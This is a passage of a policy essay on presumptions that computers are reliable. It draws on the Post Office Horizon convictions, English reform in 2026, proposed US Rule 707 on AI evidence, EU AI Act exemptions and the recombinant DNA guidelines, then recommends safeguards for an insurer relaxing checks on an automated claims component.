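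The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that most errors in computer records came from people entering wrong data, which the section did little to address. Computers had also become too complicated to certify easily, and a party relying on somebody else's computer might be unable to certify it at all. The rule could also cause pointless arguments. In a case that reached the House of Lords that year, drivers had challenged breath-test results because the machine's clock was wrong, although the clock did not affect the alcohol reading.

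Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. From 2000 the courts relied on a common law presumption that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. If a defendant could show that the software might have been faulty, the prosecution had to prove that it wasn't.

These were good reasons to change section 69, but they didn't show that it needed no replacement, and the commission's report never raised the possibility of one. The editor of a legal textbook on electronic evidence writes in the Counsel article *The presumption that computers are reliable* that those responsible at the commission "have a great deal to answer for".

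Even if computers rarely fail, a general presumption that they work correctly is a poor guide to the cases that reach court. Suppose an accounting system serves 10,000 shops and wrongly shows a shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts. It will produce 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest shopkeepers cause another 12, half the people accused will be innocent.

### What the presumption contributed to the Post Office convictions

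The Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996.

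Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. The rise was a reason to investigate Horizon, though it could also have meant that the system was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Horizon did contain faults that could create false shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed the convictions as a group.

The presumption meant the Post Office didn't have to begin each case by proving that Horizon worked. Subpostmasters had to raise a specific doubt first, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have supported one. For example, Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that defendants generally did not see.

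But the presumption was only one cause of the convictions. Prosecutors already had to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to do so. Many subpostmasters had pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding prison, so no court tested the evidence against them. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

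Section 69 might not have stopped the prosecutions either. In 1993 the House of Lords allowed a store detective with no computer expertise to vouch for a shop's tills. Fujitsu employees were willing to state that Horizon was working properly, and a court might well have accepted their evidence.

An older program called Capture gives another reason for doubt. Some branches used it in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that Capture depended on corrupted floppy disks and that "the program was wrong" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He said there were fewer than 30 cases. The Post Office opposed the first appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June that there was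 a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. If the courts agree, these people were wrongly convicted while the stricter rule still applied.

The presumption therefore seems to have made the injustice easier, mainly by removing a routine occasion to ask about Horizon's faults. A formal certificate would have added little unless defendants could also see the evidence behind it.

### Reform in England in 2026

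The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. It proposed that any reform cover software that generates evidence, including automated fraud detection and accounting systems like Horizon. It wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases, but withdrew the amendment, hoping the government would offer an alternative. In March she proposed a new scheme for challenging and testing computer evidence. Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, agreed that the presumption clearly needed to be removed (Parallel Parliament).

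The government preferred to leave the presumption in place and act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how a defendant could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Her question applies to any reform, because a right to challenge software is of little use to a defendant who can't inspect it.

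The ministry's main worry, reported in the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*, was that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. This is a fair objection to bringing back section 69 unchanged, because nearly every text message passes through a computer. Probable Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated and warns that reform will fail without money for expertise and training. A cheaper compromise would keep the presumption for undisputed evidence but require the prosecution to disclose known faults, and to prove reliability once the defendant gives a plausible reason for doubt.

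### Which machines American courts would treat as ordinary

American federal courts have been considering whether to add a check on AI evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. But someone who merely pressed a button on a facial recognition system may be able to report its answer without meeting that test. In an article summarized in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops even a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

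Proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if a person giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. It exempted "simple scientific instruments", which UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes as "basic scientific instruments".

That exception is a judgment about which machines have become ordinary. Few people would want an expert to testify in every trial that a thermometer is reliable. But a judge could easily put a pulse oximeter in the same category, even though its readings were less accurate for patients with dark skin. People can think an instrument is simple because it is easy to use, without knowing how it works or who it doesn't work for.

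The public comments showed how hard it was to define what the rule covered. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the rule did not define "machine", so even a computer printout could count. It also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth said that "the status quo already allows" AI evidence without an expert, in reply to critics who thought the rule would let it in.

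In May 2026 the advisory committee took no action on the published rule and wrote a new draft, which its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The draft covers only "artificial intelligence". It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side must receive fair notice.

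The draft drops the exception for instruments and exempts only facts that a court may accept because nobody could reasonably dispute them. This seems better because the court must consider whether a fact is beyond reasonable dispute rather than whether the machine looks simple. The accompanying note also recommends asking whether the training data represent the people involved, whether the system keeps auditable records, and whether independent evaluators and the other side can access the system.

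But the new draft would probably not cover Horizon, because it defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and Horizon mainly recorded and added up transactions. Rules written for new technology can miss older systems that people trust too much.

Bellin proposes treating AI statements as hearsay instead. Courts generally don't let witnesses repeat what another person told them, but they allow many exceptions, and Bellin thinks these would also sort good AI evidence from bad. Furman's committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because the law's usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

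Neither approach is close to becoming law. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Waiting may produce better examples to base a rule on, but defendants can't provide examples of AI mistakes they can't detect.

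### Who can relax scrutiny under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and judging creditworthiness, and imposes extra duties on systems built for them. It also provides two ways out. Under Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can decide that its own system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of these conditions:

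- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

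A system that profiles people always remains high-risk. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk has to write down its reasoning before releasing the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The authorities can overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

Under Article 7(3), the European Commission can remove a whole use from the list only if it concludes that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The Commission considers, among other criteria, how much harm the use has already caused, how easily people can reverse its effects, and whether they can avoid depending on it. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change.

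The Commission's route is better suited to normalization, because a use can build up a record and other institutions can object. A provider using Article 6(3) decides before the system goes on sale, so it must rely largely on the system's intended purpose. It also benefits from a favourable answer. Developers have a similar conflict of interest when they judge a new model against an old one under the EU Code of Practice.

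Article 6(3) can also remove the evidence of a mistake. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and, for most listed uses, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. Neither duty applies to a system that its provider has treated as exempt, even wrongly, unless an authority steps in.

Requiring the Commission to approve every document sorter would waste a lot of time, so some self-assessment is reasonable. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, by the compliance consultant Bauer (2026), draft Commission guidelines would at least close one loophole. Adding a person who could not in fact overturn a system's output would not make the system exempt. But a person with that power can still miss mistakes. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans, and 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance came from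 automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws will start on 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies more time to prepare but postpones the logs and incident reports that could show whether a use still needs special scrutiny. The Commission originally proposed that the amendments end registration for systems exempt under Article 6(3), so providers should check the final text before relying on the 2024 wording.

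People harmed in the meantime may get more help from new product liability rules, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt. Under these rules, courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the injured person shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This is close to the opposite of the English presumption. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a customer whose insurer paid too little.

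The AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply to windscreen claims either, because its entry for insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The insurer therefore has to choose most of its own safeguards.

### A committee that loosened its rules in public

The US guidelines on recombinant DNA offer a more open model. The scientists who proposed the first safety rules in 1975 were almost all biologists, but other people soon demanded a say. When Cambridge considered its own rules, Mayor Alfred Vellucci said that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake". A local review board then met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and scientists from Harvard and MIT had to explain their experiments to people outside the field.

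The national guidelines of 1976 banned some experiments and required different levels of containment for the rest. NIH loosened the guidelines in steps, with major revisions at the end of 1978, in 1980 and in 1982. Its advisory committee discussed proposed changes in public, and NIH published them for comment. From the end of 1978, the committee included more members from outside molecular biology.

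Much of the evidence concerned K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli. Specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ, because the strain survives poorly in the human gut and lacks other traits it would need. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself.

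Critics thought this evidence answered too narrow a question. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the Falmouth meeting had concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and that summaries of its conclusions gave less attention to other dangers, such as K-12 passing its new DNA to hardier bacteria. Many of the scientists advising on the rules also worked in a field that would benefit from looser ones.

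The objection was reasonable, because evidence about a weakened strain can't show that every other organism is safe. But the committee kept stricter rules for more dangerous organisms. In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the biologists who had called for the original halt, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, and the committee refused. No epidemic followed the changes, which supports the decision about K-12 but doesn't show that every argument for it was sound.

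Public meetings take time, and an insurer doesn't need one to change how it handles windscreen claims. It can still copy the practice of sharing the evidence with people who might disagree before it decides. These could include the fraud team, customer representatives and an outside auditor.

### What to settle before reducing the checks

The insurer first has to decide who approves relaxing the checks. The claims manager knows the work best but also saves money if the checks end. A risk officer who doesn't share in those savings could decide instead, using evidence from the manager and recording any objections.

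The insurer also needs a rule about the burden of proof. Requiring it to prove that every payment is correct would bring back full checking, while requiring customers to prove a fault in the component would repeat the problem that subpostmasters faced. A customer who gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a repair bill higher than the payment, should get a fresh decision from a person who hasn't seen the component's answer. If 1 percent of customers asked for this, there would be 100 reviews a month, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. The insurer should apply a stricter standard when it accuses someone of fraud, and should never make that accusation based on the component's answer alone.

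These reviews depend on records, so for each claim the insurer should keep the documents the component received, its answer, the versions of the model and instructions, and any later correction, at least until the customer can no longer sue. Its contract should require the supplier to disclose known faults and allow the insurer to report them to a customer or court in a dispute. Some material may need protection, because publishing the exact fraud tests would help fraudsters. An independent expert could examine this material in confidence.

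The relaxation should also have an end date. The English presumption went 25 years without an official review, while software changed enormously. If the insurer's decision expires after a year, someone has to use recent samples and disputes to justify renewing it, even if none of the return conditions has been met. Requiring the same paperwork every year regardless of risk would turn renewal into a formality, so the insurer could allow longer periods for an unchanged component with a good record.

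Finally, the insurer should tell customers when the component decided a claim, that they can challenge the decision, and how to easily reach someone with the authority to change it. European data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Someone should also look for patterns across the disputes. Subpostmasters who called the Post Office's helpline were often told that nobody else was having problems with Horizon, and each had to argue their case alone while the system was failing many others.
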